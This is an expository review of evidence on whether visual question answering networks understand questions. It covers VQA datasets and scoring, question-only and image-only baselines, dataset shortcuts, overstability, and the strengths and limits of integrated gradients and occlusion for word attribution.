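# Whether neural networks understand the questions they answer: evidence from visual question answering

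## How visual question answering works and what understanding a question would require

In visual question answering (VQA), an artificial intelligence system receives a picture and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to answer the question. A typical question is "How many slices of pizza are there?"; a harder one is "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" The task combines computer vision with natural language processing, and it has practical uses, such as telling blind people what is in front of their phone's camera. It appealed to researchers largely because answers are easy to grade. When *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, programs could already write passable captions, but a vague caption fits many pictures and is hard to grade. The answer to a question has to give one particular fact, usually in a word or two.

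A system can answer a question correctly while using little of it. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) showed a system a picture of a building and asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The system correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". Interpreting such a result requires knowing where the questions came from, how answers are scored and how the system processes a question.

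### The data and the score

Many of the early experiments use VQA 1.0, a dataset that Agrawal and colleagues released. It contains 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in them. Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote three questions for each photograph, 614,163 in all. Their instructions were to stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise objects, places and facial expressions, using questions that any human could answer easily by looking at the picture but could not answer without it.

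Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. About 89% of the answers are a single word. About 38% of the questions have a "yes" or "no" answer, and another 12% have a number as the answer. Within each kind of question, a few answers are much more common than the rest, so a system can score higher by using the answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs regardless of what the picture shows.

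The people who wrote the questions had the picture in front of them, so nearly every question fits its picture. The people who answered were told to try their best even if a question made no sense, and to guess if they did not know. They could click a separate button to show they were unsure, but this did not affect the score. As a result, the data contain very few examples of people declining to answer. "Unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" together make up about 0.14% of the answers.

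The score for a system's answer is

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Suppose ten people answer "What color is the ball?" and six write "red and white", two "red", one "white" and one "white and red". A system that answers "red and white" scores 1. "Red" scores 2/3, "white" 1/3 and "blue" 0. "White and red" also scores only 1/3, although it means the same as "red and white", because the scoring program compares strings of characters. The program ignores capitals, articles and punctuation and turns number words into digits, but it does not match synonyms.

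Published figures use a slightly stricter version, which leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten results. In the example, "red" scores 2/3 in the eight cases where both people who wrote it remain and 1/3 in the other two, which averages to 0.6. This allows a fair comparison with humans, whose answers Agrawal and colleagues scored against those of the remaining nine. Humans reach 83.3% overall, above 95% on yes/no questions and about 73% on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. A system that scores 60% is therefore about 23 points below human performance, rather than 40. The formula uses only the answers, not the question, and it is sometimes generous. If six people answer "yes" and four answer "no", both answers get full marks.

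### How a system of 2017 produces an answer

*Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) describes a system that was slightly more accurate than its predecessors and much simpler than many of them. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose it for their tests because it was easy to reproduce, so this section follows one question through it.

The program splits a question, such as Kazemi and Elqursh's example "What color is the ball?", into words, with a limit of fifteen. It converts each word into a list of 300 numbers, called a word vector. The vectors go in order into a recurrent network, which carries a state from one word to the next. This network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), and its state consists of 1,024 numbers. The state after the last word, s, is the only information about the question that later stages receive, so a word that has no effect on s cannot affect the answer.

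A second network processes the picture. Its makers had already trained it to classify photographs, and Kazemi and Elqursh used it unchanged. It turns the picture into a 14 by 14 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. These numbers are called the picture features.

The step that brings the two together is attention. For each grid position l, a small network F takes s and the features φ at that position and returns a score. The system converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the features:

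α_l = exp F(s, φ_l) / Σ_k exp F(s, φ_k)

x = Σ_l α_l φ_l

If training has gone well, the positions that show the ball receive large weights, and x mostly describes the ball. The system computes two such averages with different weights. When Kazemi and Elqursh replaced attention with a plain average over the whole picture, accuracy on the validation set (questions held back from training) fell only from 60.95% to 57.72%.

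Finally, a classifier takes the two averages and s and assigns a probability to each of the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. For the ball, "red and white" gets 0.33, "red" 0.22, "white and red" 0.19 and "white" 0.17, so the system answers "red and white". The 3,000 answers cover 92% of those in the validation set, and the system cannot produce the other 8% however well it handles the question.

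Training adjusts the numbers inside the networks so that the answers people gave become more probable, with no separate reward for using a particular word. If "how" and "bricks" are enough to predict "very" most of the time, the network gains little by using "symmetrical". Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, studied three systems of the same general kind, one without attention and two with it. They similarly remarked that the odd behaviour they found was in a sense correct, since the training objective is to capture the statistics of the dataset. Another cause is that the word vectors in Kazemi and Elqursh's system start from random values and are learned only from VQA questions, so a word that is rare in those questions has little chance to acquire a useful vector.

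### How a current model produces an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a general model that takes pictures and text and generates text. It is usually built around a large language model, a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that VQA is often just another prompt for such a model.

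The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one design in detail. A vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes features for each. A small network, the merger, then compresses every two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a vector the same length as the language model's word vectors. *VTCBench* (2025), a set of tests for VLMs, calculates that with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 896 × 896 / (16 × 16 × 4) = 784 visual tokens. The question "What color is the ball?" adds fewer than ten text tokens.

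All of these go into one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes the picture's vectors as sitting in the language model's context like those of any other token. (Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model.) The model then generates the answer t₁, t₂, … token by token, each conditional on the picture v, the question q and whatever it has already produced:

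p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = Π_i p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q)

Here the model keeps every word of the question available at every step of computing the answer, instead of compressing the question into a single vector before combining it with the image.

Designs have since changed slightly. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a shift from connecting a separate image encoder to an already trained language model towards training on images and text together from the start. Qwen3.5 takes the newer approach, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), but its visual tokens still enter the same stream as the words, so the outline above still applies.

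A VLM differs from the 2017 system in several ways that affect how one can test it and what the results mean. Its answers are free-form, so exact matching would mark a correct reply such as "The ball is red and white" as wrong. Experimenters therefore have to prescribe a format, offer a choice of answers or find another way to grade. The reply can also vary between runs if the program samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. In that case, a different answer to a reworded question may have nothing to do with the rewording.

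A VLM can also decline to answer by writing "There is no ball in this picture", whereas the older classifier could at best pick something like "unknown" from its list, an answer that almost never appeared in its training data. These limits in design and data largely explain why the 2017 system answers senseless questions, but they don't explain why a VLM would.

Removing the picture also works differently in a VLM. The older systems need picture features as input, so something has to be substituted for them; Agrawal, Batra and Parikh used an average. A VLM can be given the question alone as ordinary text. VLMs are also trained on much more than VQA questions. Qwen3-VL started from a fully trained language model and was then trained on more than two trillion tokens, which included captions, documents and plain text as well as VQA examples. It is therefore much less likely than an older system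 to fail on a rare word, but when it answers correctly without needing the picture, the source of the answer is harder to trace than in a system trained on a single dataset.

### What understanding a question requires

For testing purposes, a system understands a question if it meets three conditions. First, its answer should change when a change to the question changes the correct answer. Given a picture of a red and white ball, it should answer "What shape is the ball?" and "What color is the ball?" differently. Second, its answer should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing the meaning, so "Which color does the ball have?" should get the same answer as "What color is the ball?" Third, it should withhold an answer when the question does not apply to the picture, and preferably point out what is wrong. If the picture has no dog, it should not answer "What color is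 the dog?" with a color.

The conditions are evidence of understanding only when a program meets all of them, because it can meet one without understanding the question. A program that always says "yes" gives the same answer however a question is reworded. One that answers at random will usually change its answer when it should, and one that always refuses will never answer a question about a dog that isn't in the image.

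The same conditions apply to systems that answer questions about text. *Are you tough enough?* (2018) combines the first two into the requirement that a reliable system should not react to changes in its input until they change the meaning. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into a testing method, borrowed from software engineering, that examines only inputs and outputs. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as adding a typing error. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) combines six kinds of meaning-preserving change with questions that have no answer, which covers the second and third conditions but not the first.

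Ribeiro and colleagues also show why accuracy cannot replace such tests. They examined BERT and RoBERTa, two text models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The models were right 91.1% and 91.3% of the time on the standard benchmark. On pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before", BERT failed 98% of the time and RoBERTa 34%, a difference that their benchmark accuracy did not reveal. All of these tests measure behaviour, however, and philosophers and researchers dispute whether any amount of behaviour can show that a system understands.

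Failures of the first two conditions are called oversensitivity and overstability, terms that go back to Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Image classifiers were known to be oversensitive, meaning that an invisible change to a picture could change the label they gave it. Jia and Liang found the opposite weakness in systems that answer questions about a paragraph. When they added a sentence that shared words with the question but didn't answer it, the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. They called this overstability because the systems treated sentences with different meanings as if they were the same.

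Jia and Liang altered the paragraph, and Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the same idea to the question. Overstability here means keeping the same answer when a change to the question should change the answer. Oversensitivity means changing the answer when the question is altered without changing its meaning.

Either term can be misapplied. An unchanged answer is a fault only if the correct answer has changed, and a question's meaning can change without changing its correct answer. For example, "Is the ball red?" and "Is the ball round?" can both be correctly answered "yes". Rewording a question can also change its meaning unintentionally. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) illustrates oversensitivity with "What organization is the IPCC a part of?" and the variant "What is the part of IPCC organization?" The garbled variant could fairly be read as asking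 for a part of the IPCC, in which case a different answer is not an error. Jia and Liang had avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

Overstability also doesn't show whether the system ignores the word in question or uses it but misinterprets it. In Mudrakarta and colleagues' example about bricks, the system seems to ignore words. Its answer stayed "very" for "how spherical are the white bricks", and even for "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". A system that took "left" to mean "right" and vice versa would change its answer when the two words were swapped, as it should, but would pick the wrong object each time. Catching this error requires checking whether the answers are correct, because a test that only counts changed answers would miss it.

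Even the bricks example does not prove that "symmetrical" had no influence on the answer. The word might have lowered the probability of "very" from 0.6 to 0.5 and still left it the most likely answer. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the system misinterpreted the question. A system can interpret "how many" correctly and still miscount the pizza slices.

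## What a system can score from the question alone, the picture alone or neither

A system can do fairly well on VQA 1.0 without looking at the pictures, because many of the questions have a predictable answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that always answers "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without reading the rest of the question.

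### Where the predictable answers come from

The main cause is that the question writers could see the picture. Hardly anyone asks "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about a picture with no clock tower. Kafle and Kanan (2017) found in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* that 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The same thing happens with other kinds of question. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh noticed that people asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it.

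Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, collected questions from people who could not see the picture. Each questioner read a one-line caption, then asked ten questions of a partner who could see the picture. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in VQA. The two tasks differ in other ways (the caption had already told the questioners what the main objects were), but the drop is large and in the expected direction. Even with questions written this way, seeing the picture helped a system only slightly. When one of the paper's systems ranked 100 candidate answers, it put the human's answer first 41.24% of the time from the question alone and 43.33% of the time when it also had the picture.

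A person can guess some answers from knowledge of the world, such as "yellow" for "What color is the banana?", an example from Agrawal and colleagues. Other answers, probably including "tennis", are predictable only because of which photographs are in the collection. COCO has many pictures of tennis players, but a person who hasn't seen the collection wouldn't know that.

People do worse than machines when neither can see the picture. Agrawal and colleagues asked workers to answer the questions blind, and the workers scored 40.81%. The best question-only system in the same paper scored 50.39%. On yes/no questions the workers scored 67.60%, below the 70.81% that a program gets by always answering "yes". Exact string matching also lowers people's scores more, since a trained system learns which wording the dataset favours. Even so, a good part of the question-only score seems to come from knowing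 the dataset rather than from common sense.

### What the baselines score

The simplest baseline gives the same answer to every question. A question-only baseline is usually a VQA system without its picture input, trained from scratch on questions and answers. An image-only baseline keeps the picture input and leaves out the question. The table gives percent accuracy on VQA 1.0. Goyal and colleagues used the validation set, while Agrawal and colleagues used a separate test set and trained on more data, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

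| System | Goyal and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 29.66 |
| Picture only | – | 28.13 |
| Most common answer for each kind of question | – | 37.54 |
| Question only (LSTM) | 48.21 | 50.39 |
| Question and picture, no attention | 54.40 | 57.75 |
| Question and picture, with attention | 57.09 | – |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 60.36 | – |

In the first column, a network given only the question scores about 21 points higher than a system that always answers "yes". Adding the picture to much the same network raises the score by another 6 points, and the best system of 2016 scored 12 points above the question-only baseline.

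Answering "yes" to every question scores 27%, even though only about 38% of the questions are yes/no questions and about 59% of the individual answers to those are "yes". The score is this high because an answer gets full marks if it matches at least three of the ten answers collected for that question. "Yes" therefore scores about 71% on yes/no questions, and 71% of 38% is 27%.

The averages also include some kinds of question on which the picture did not help. In Agrawal and colleagues' breakdown, a question-only system scored 43.78% on "How many" questions, and a system that also had the picture scored 40.33%. People who could see the picture scored 86.32%. On "What color" questions, the picture raised the score from 33.37% to 43.53%.

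### Why a uniform answer distribution would not be enough

An obvious remedy is to make all the answers equally common. This would defeat a program that always says "yes", but it would not defeat one that reads the question. Ignoring partial credit, the best a program can do with no input is

max_a P(a)

where P(a) is the share of questions whose correct answer is a. If the program can read the question q, it can do as well as

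Σ_q P(q) max_a P(a | q)

and making P(a) uniform puts no limit on this second quantity.

According to Goyal and colleagues' figures, the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of questions that begin "Is the man standing". Suppose a test has 28 clock questions and 72 standing questions, with answers in these proportions. About 50 of the 100 correct answers are then "yes", so a program that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. A program that is given only the questions, without the pictures, can answer "yes" to the clock questions and "no" to the standing questions and get about 27 + 50 = 77 right.

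Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) had already argued in *Yin and Yang* that each question has to be balanced individually. They found that always answering "yes" was right for 68% of the yes/no questions in VQA, while a network given only the question was right for more than 78%. Both groups therefore collected pairs of pictures for which the same question has different answers.

Kafle and Kanan changed the scoring instead. In their dataset, "two" is the answer to more than 35% of the counting questions. They compute accuracy separately for each answer and then average, so with 16 possible answers a program that always answers "two" gets 1/16, or about 6%. This removes the reward for giving the same answer to every question of one kind, but it is less effective against a system that has learned that particular objects usually come in particular numbers.

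### Does an empty question show reliance on the picture?

Two studies tested trained systems without the question and drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same result. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh's system without attention scored 24% from the picture alone, about 44% of its full score of 54%. They described VQA models as "heavily driven by question". Mudrakarta and colleagues gave Kazemi and Elqursh's system empty questions, and it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy of 61.1%. They concluded that the model relied largely on the picture.

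With empty questions, the network Mudrakarta and colleagues tested kept 44.3% of its original 61.1% accuracy, an absolute score of about 27.1%. Always answering "yes" scores 27.38% on the same validation set, or 44.8% of the original accuracy. The 44.3% figure therefore does not support their reading, because a network that ignored the picture and answered "yes" to every empty question would do as well.

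A system can use the picture and still score lower than one that always answers "yes". Agrawal and colleagues' image-only system scored 64.01% on yes/no questions, compared with 70.81% for always answering "yes". On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, it scored 3.77%, compared with 1.15%. The picture was its only input, so any variation in its answers came from the picture, but without the question it often gave the wrong kind of answer.

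The test itself also has a problem, because neither system was trained on empty questions. A system's answers to them are therefore a poor guide to how much it uses the picture to answer real ones.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh have better evidence for their view than the 24%. They replaced either the question or the picture with an average over many examples and then put the real input back. Restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the picture did. They also looked at 263 questions that each occur with at least 25 pictures. For 56% of these questions, the system without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the pictures. The figures for two systems with attention were 42% and 40%.

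Repeating an answer can be correct, since many pictures share a correct answer. When the system without attention repeated an answer on just over half of a question's pictures, its accuracy on those questions was 56%, slightly better than its overall score. I still think the repetition is decent evidence that the question mattered more than the picture, at least in that system.

### Choosing the right comparison

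When a system is tested with an input removed, its score should be compared with the score from always giving the single answer that scores best, which is about 27% on VQA 1.0, rather than with zero. If the system still receives the opening words of the question, its score should be compared with the 37.54% available from giving the most common answer for each kind of question.

In multiple-choice tests, the answer options are an input too. Visual7W, another dataset of questions about COCO pictures, offers four options per question, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, trained a small network to judge whether a picture, a question and an option belong together. Given only the options, it chose correctly 52.9% of the time.

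Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, worked out why. People had made up the wrong options for each question, and they seldom used phrases that were correct answers elsewhere. Each correct answer appears as a wrong option 7.2 times on average, when chance would give 10.7. This makes it possible to score an option by counting:

score = times correct / (times correct + times wrong / 3)

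Dividing the wrong count by 3 adjusts for each question having three wrong options. An answer with the average counts, 3.6 times correct and 7.2 times wrong, scores 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6. A phrase that appeared only as a wrong option scores 0, and one that never appeared in training scores 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring option gives the correct answer 48.73% of the time, without using a neural network, the question or the picture.

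Chao and colleagues also measured how much the question adds when the picture and answer options are already given. Adding the question raised their network's accuracy from 62.4% to 65.7%, and people's from 75.3% to 88.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the network makes poor use of the question, which seems reasonable given how much room it had to improve.

Some recent tests report how well models score when part of the input is withheld. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports 29.96% accuracy when models see only the answer options, about 5 points above chance. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) finds that newer models can still answer many visual questions without the picture.

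In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) argue that even the best fixed answer is too weak a baseline, and that researchers should report what a system scores from each input alone. In one of their examples, a program answers questions about a simulated house from a series of views. The full system scored 64.0%, which is 44 points more than always giving the most common answer (19.8%) but only 15 points more than a version given just the question (48.8%). On another dataset, whose makers had randomised the scenes, the full system scored 88.3% and neither input alone scored above 44%.

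A low question-only score does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this using a task in which a system must say whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They hid a code word in each sentence so that only the combination of the two words revealed the label. A system that sees both sentences can therefore label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence, even though a system that sees only one gets no help from its code word.

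They found a milder version in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.10%. Adding a single noun from the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although a person would usually learn nothing useful from that noun. In VQA, a system might similarly combine "what sport" with a racket in the picture. It would fail if either the picture or the question were removed, even though it ignored most of the question's words.

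### Systems that ignore word order

Some early systems could not have understood many questions, because they discarded word order. A bag-of-words system records only which words occur. "Is the dog chasing the cat?" and "Is the cat chasing the dog?" are therefore the same input, and the system must give both the same answer for a given picture.

*Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2015) describes a system of this kind that adds evidence from the words to evidence from the picture. It scored 55.72%. Agrawal and colleagues' single-layer LSTM system, which reads the words in order, had scored 53.74% on the same test, and the best system in the paper's comparison scored 57.22%.

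The system only adds points from the words to points from the picture, so we can see how much each contributed to an answer. For one picture and the question "what are they doing", the highest-scoring answer from the words alone was "playing wii", with 10.62 points. The system correctly answered "playing baseball", which had 8.66 points from the words and 2.01 from the picture, 10.67 in total. The picture changed the answer even though most of the points came from the words, so a large contribution from the question does not show that a system ignored the picture.

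Agrawal and colleagues had compared the two ways of reading a question more directly. Their bag-of-words system scored 48.09% without the picture and 52.64% with it, while their single-layer LSTM scored 48.76% and 53.74%. The bag-of-words system kept a little information about word order because it separately recorded common first, second and third words.

On Visual7W, again without pictures, Jabri and colleagues got 58.5% from their best bag-of-words model and 54.3% from their best LSTM. They suspected that the dataset was too small to train the LSTM properly, so word order may have held information that the LSTM failed to learn. But in 2015 and 2016 a system that ignored word order, and so could not distinguish which animal was chasing which, could score about as well as most of its competitors.

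## Measuring which words of the question produce the answer

Removing the whole question shows how much a system depends on it, but not which words it depends on. Attribution methods score each word by how much it contributed to the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

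### How integrated gradients works

A VQA network represents each word of the question as a list of numbers. A program can compute the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the answer changes as one of those numbers changes. A large gradient for the numbers that represent "color" suggests that the word influences the answer.

The gradient at the real question can mislead, because the probability may already have levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x is irrelevant, but reducing x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

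Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from an uninformative input, the baseline, and measuring the gradient at many points between it and the real input. Mudrakarta and colleagues' baseline was the same picture with an empty question. In an empty question, every word vector is the padding vector, the filler that brings short questions up to a fixed length. The program moves all the word vectors in a straight line from padding to their real values, in small equal steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. In symbols, the attribution of the i-th number is

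IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the probability of the answer, x is the real question, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. A word in Kazemi and Elqursh's network has 300 numbers, so its attribution is the sum of 300 such terms. It can be negative if the word made the answer less likely.

The attributions add up to the change in the answer's probability, a property called completeness:

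Σ_i IG_i(x, x′) = F(x) − F(x′)

A program can only approximate the integral, but completeness also makes it possible to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise using more steps if it is further off.

Take an invented network that answers "How many dogs?" about a picture of two dogs. To keep the arithmetic short, each word is a single number that goes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The probability of the answer "2" is

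F = 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.6hm

where h stands for "how" and m for "many". "Dogs" does not appear in the formula, so this network ignores it. The gradient is 0.6m for "how" and 0.2 + 0.6h for "many".

| Fraction of the way | Probability of "2" | Gradient for "how" | Gradient for "many" | Gradient for "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
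| Average over the path | | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each word moves a distance of 1, so the averages in the last row are the attributions. They add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A program that took 20 steps and used the gradient at the end of each would get 0.315 and 0.515, a total about 4% too high.

In this network, "how" has an effect only when "many" is also present. The attributions, 0.3 for "how" and 0.5 for "many", don't show this because the method splits the words' joint effect of 0.6 equally between them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

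### Which words scored highest in the 2017 network

Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions for the answer to which the network gave the highest probability. They kept the picture in the baseline to measure only the influence of the words, given that picture.

They left out every question for which the network gave the same top answer when the question was empty, because they considered attributions uninformative in such cases. This probably removed many questions, since the network still scored about 27% on empty ones. The exclusion is stricter than the mathematics requires. If "yes" is the top answer both times but the full question raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the attributions still divide that change of 0.4 among the words. The remaining questions are also those on which the words had the most effect, so they aren't typical of the whole dataset.

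The question about how symmetrical the white bricks are was one of those remaining. Only a few of its words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. Mudrakarta and colleagues made their senseless variants by changing words with low attributions. Besides the variants about spherical and speaking bricks, they tried "how soon are the bricks fading on either side of the building", and the answer was again "very".

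All three variants keep "how" and "bricks", so they support the low scores of the other words but do not test the high scores. Testing those would require a question such as "Are the white bricks symmetrical?", which removes "how" but keeps the adjective.

Across the dataset, the words with the highest attributions were mostly ones like "there", "what", "how" and "doing", while nouns and other informative words often had very low attributions. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often each had the highest attribution in its question, the top six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspected that the network uses such words to determine the type of answer, then picks an answer of that type that fits the picture.

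This ranking favours common words. "What" occurs in far more questions than "dog", so it can score highest in more questions even if "dog" scores higher whenever both are present. The ranking therefore cannot show by itself that the network neglects nouns. The observation that nouns often score very low is more relevant, but Mudrakarta and colleagues do not say how often this happens.

In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) also computed each word's average attribution, so that common words wouldn't score higher just because they appear often. The network was similar to Kazemi and Elqursh's, and the questions came from VQA 2.0, a later version of the dataset. "What", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently scored high. However, Halbe only considered words with little content of their own, to build phrases that could be added to a question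 without changing its meaning. The result confirms that such words matter, but Halbe didn't compare them with nouns.

### What happens when one word is dropped

A simpler way to measure a word's importance, called occlusion, is to delete the word and see how much the probability of the original answer changes. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (Goyal, Mohapatra et al., 2016) applied occlusion to a VQA network that processed the question with an LSTM and had no attention mechanism. When the network answered "broccoli" to a question about a vegetable, for example, "vegetable" was the most important word.

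Occlusion and integrated gradients can give different scores for the same network. In the invented example, deleting "how" lowers the probability of "2" from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6, and deleting "many" lowers it to 0.1, a drop of 0.8. The drops add up to 1.4, although the whole question raised the probability by only 0.8. Occlusion counts the two words' joint effect twice because deleting either word removes it.

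Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues had no data on which words people consider important, so they grouped words by part of speech. For each group they calculated how likely a word was to be the most important one in its question. They expected a sensible system to rely most on nouns and on question words such as "what" and "how" (wh-words). Wh-words ranked highest, followed by adjectives and nouns. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to focus on appropriate words.

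Mudrakarta and colleagues also found that wh-words mattered a lot, but treated this as a weakness. The difference is partly a matter of interpretation. "How many" means the answer should be a number, so a system that understood the question would need those words too. A high score for "how" is worrying only if the words that specify what to count have little effect.

The two studies seem to disagree about nouns, but perhaps less than their conclusions suggest. The top two words in Mudrakarta and colleagues' ranking, "color" and "many", mainly indicate what type of answer to give. In the standard part-of-speech labels that Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues used, "color" is normally a noun and "many" an adjective. Nouns and adjectives could therefore rank high partly because of these two words, with words like "ball" and "bricks" contributing much less. The studies also used different networks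 and scoring methods, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement is real.

### Why a low score does not prove that a word had no influence

A word can score low because other words carry the same information. Suppose either "how" or "many" is enough for the invented network:

F = 0.1 + 0.8 × min(1, h + m)

If two words in a question provide the same hint, deleting either one may not change the probability of the answer. Occlusion then gives both a score of zero, even if deleting both would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Integrated gradients handles this better and gives each word 0.4. But if eight words all provided the same hint, each would get only 0.1, and a reader might conclude that none of them mattered much.

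The scores also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for text, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, though they admit that it isn't a valid input. According to *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), a baseline made from the padding vector could by accident lie close to some words' vectors and far from others. A word close to the baseline would hardly move along the path and would get little credit.

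Some text models offer an alternative to the padding baseline, a special mask vector that stands for a missing word during training. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares the two to find a baseline that gives an output near zero. For inputs of 100 tokens, one model's output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding.

Even with a good baseline, the path runs through points that do not correspond to any words. A vector halfway between padding and "symmetrical" may be unlike any input the network was trained on, a problem that *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also mentions. Researchers must also choose which version of the method to use. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists eight, which differ in the baseline, the number of steps and whether they explain a probability or the raw score behind it.

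Each attribution also applies only to one answer to one question about one picture. It measures how the answer's probability changes between padding and the actual words, not how it would change if a different word replaced one of them. Replacing "symmetrical" with "asymmetrical" might change the answer completely, even if replacing it with padding had almost no effect.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. For reasonably flexible networks, attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when an input changes. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate contributions from each input, every input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions.

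This is because an attribution is a total over the whole path. If changing a word's vector first raises the probability by 0.4 and then lowers it by 0.4, the word's attribution is zero, even though the output is very sensitive to it. Two networks can therefore have identical attributions but respond quite differently to a changed word. The theorem concerns what is possible across all networks of a given kind, so it doesn't show that the attributions for Kazemi and Elqursh's network were wrong. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend changing the input many times and observing the output directly.

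Mudrakarta and colleagues did something similar by altering the questions. Strange attributions could mean that the network is strange or that the method is faulty, and the attributions alone can't show which. If "symmetrical" matters little, replacing it should leave the answer unchanged, and it did.

In larger checks of the same kind, replacing the subject of a question with a noun that consistently scored low usually left the answer unchanged. Adding phrases made of high-scoring words lowered accuracy more than adding phrases made of low-scoring ones. The attributions were therefore useful for finding weaknesses, whether or not each score was accurate.

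A drawback of altering questions is that a network may change its answer simply because it has never seen anything like the new question. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to similar tests on pictures. The objection applies mainly when the answer changes. When the network still answers "very" to a question about speaking bricks, the oddness of the question can't explain why the answer stayed the same, so the evidence that the network made little use of the altered words is stronger.

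### Attribution in vision-language models

It is unclear whether wh-words still influence current models' answers more than nouns do. Recent studies suggest that content words matter and that, in multiple-choice tests, the answer options matter more than the question. But they mostly use fairly small open models, and none repeats Mudrakarta and colleagues' experiment.

Integrated gradients is harder to apply to a VLM because there is no obvious baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that generate text token by token have usually not learned to treat any vector as missing information. Both zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them.

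*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) describes one workaround, which replaces the user's text with padding and the picture with a black image but leaves the fixed parts of the prompt unchanged. The resulting scores measure the joint effect of the picture and the text, whereas Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the picture constant. The calculation used eight steps, well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient.

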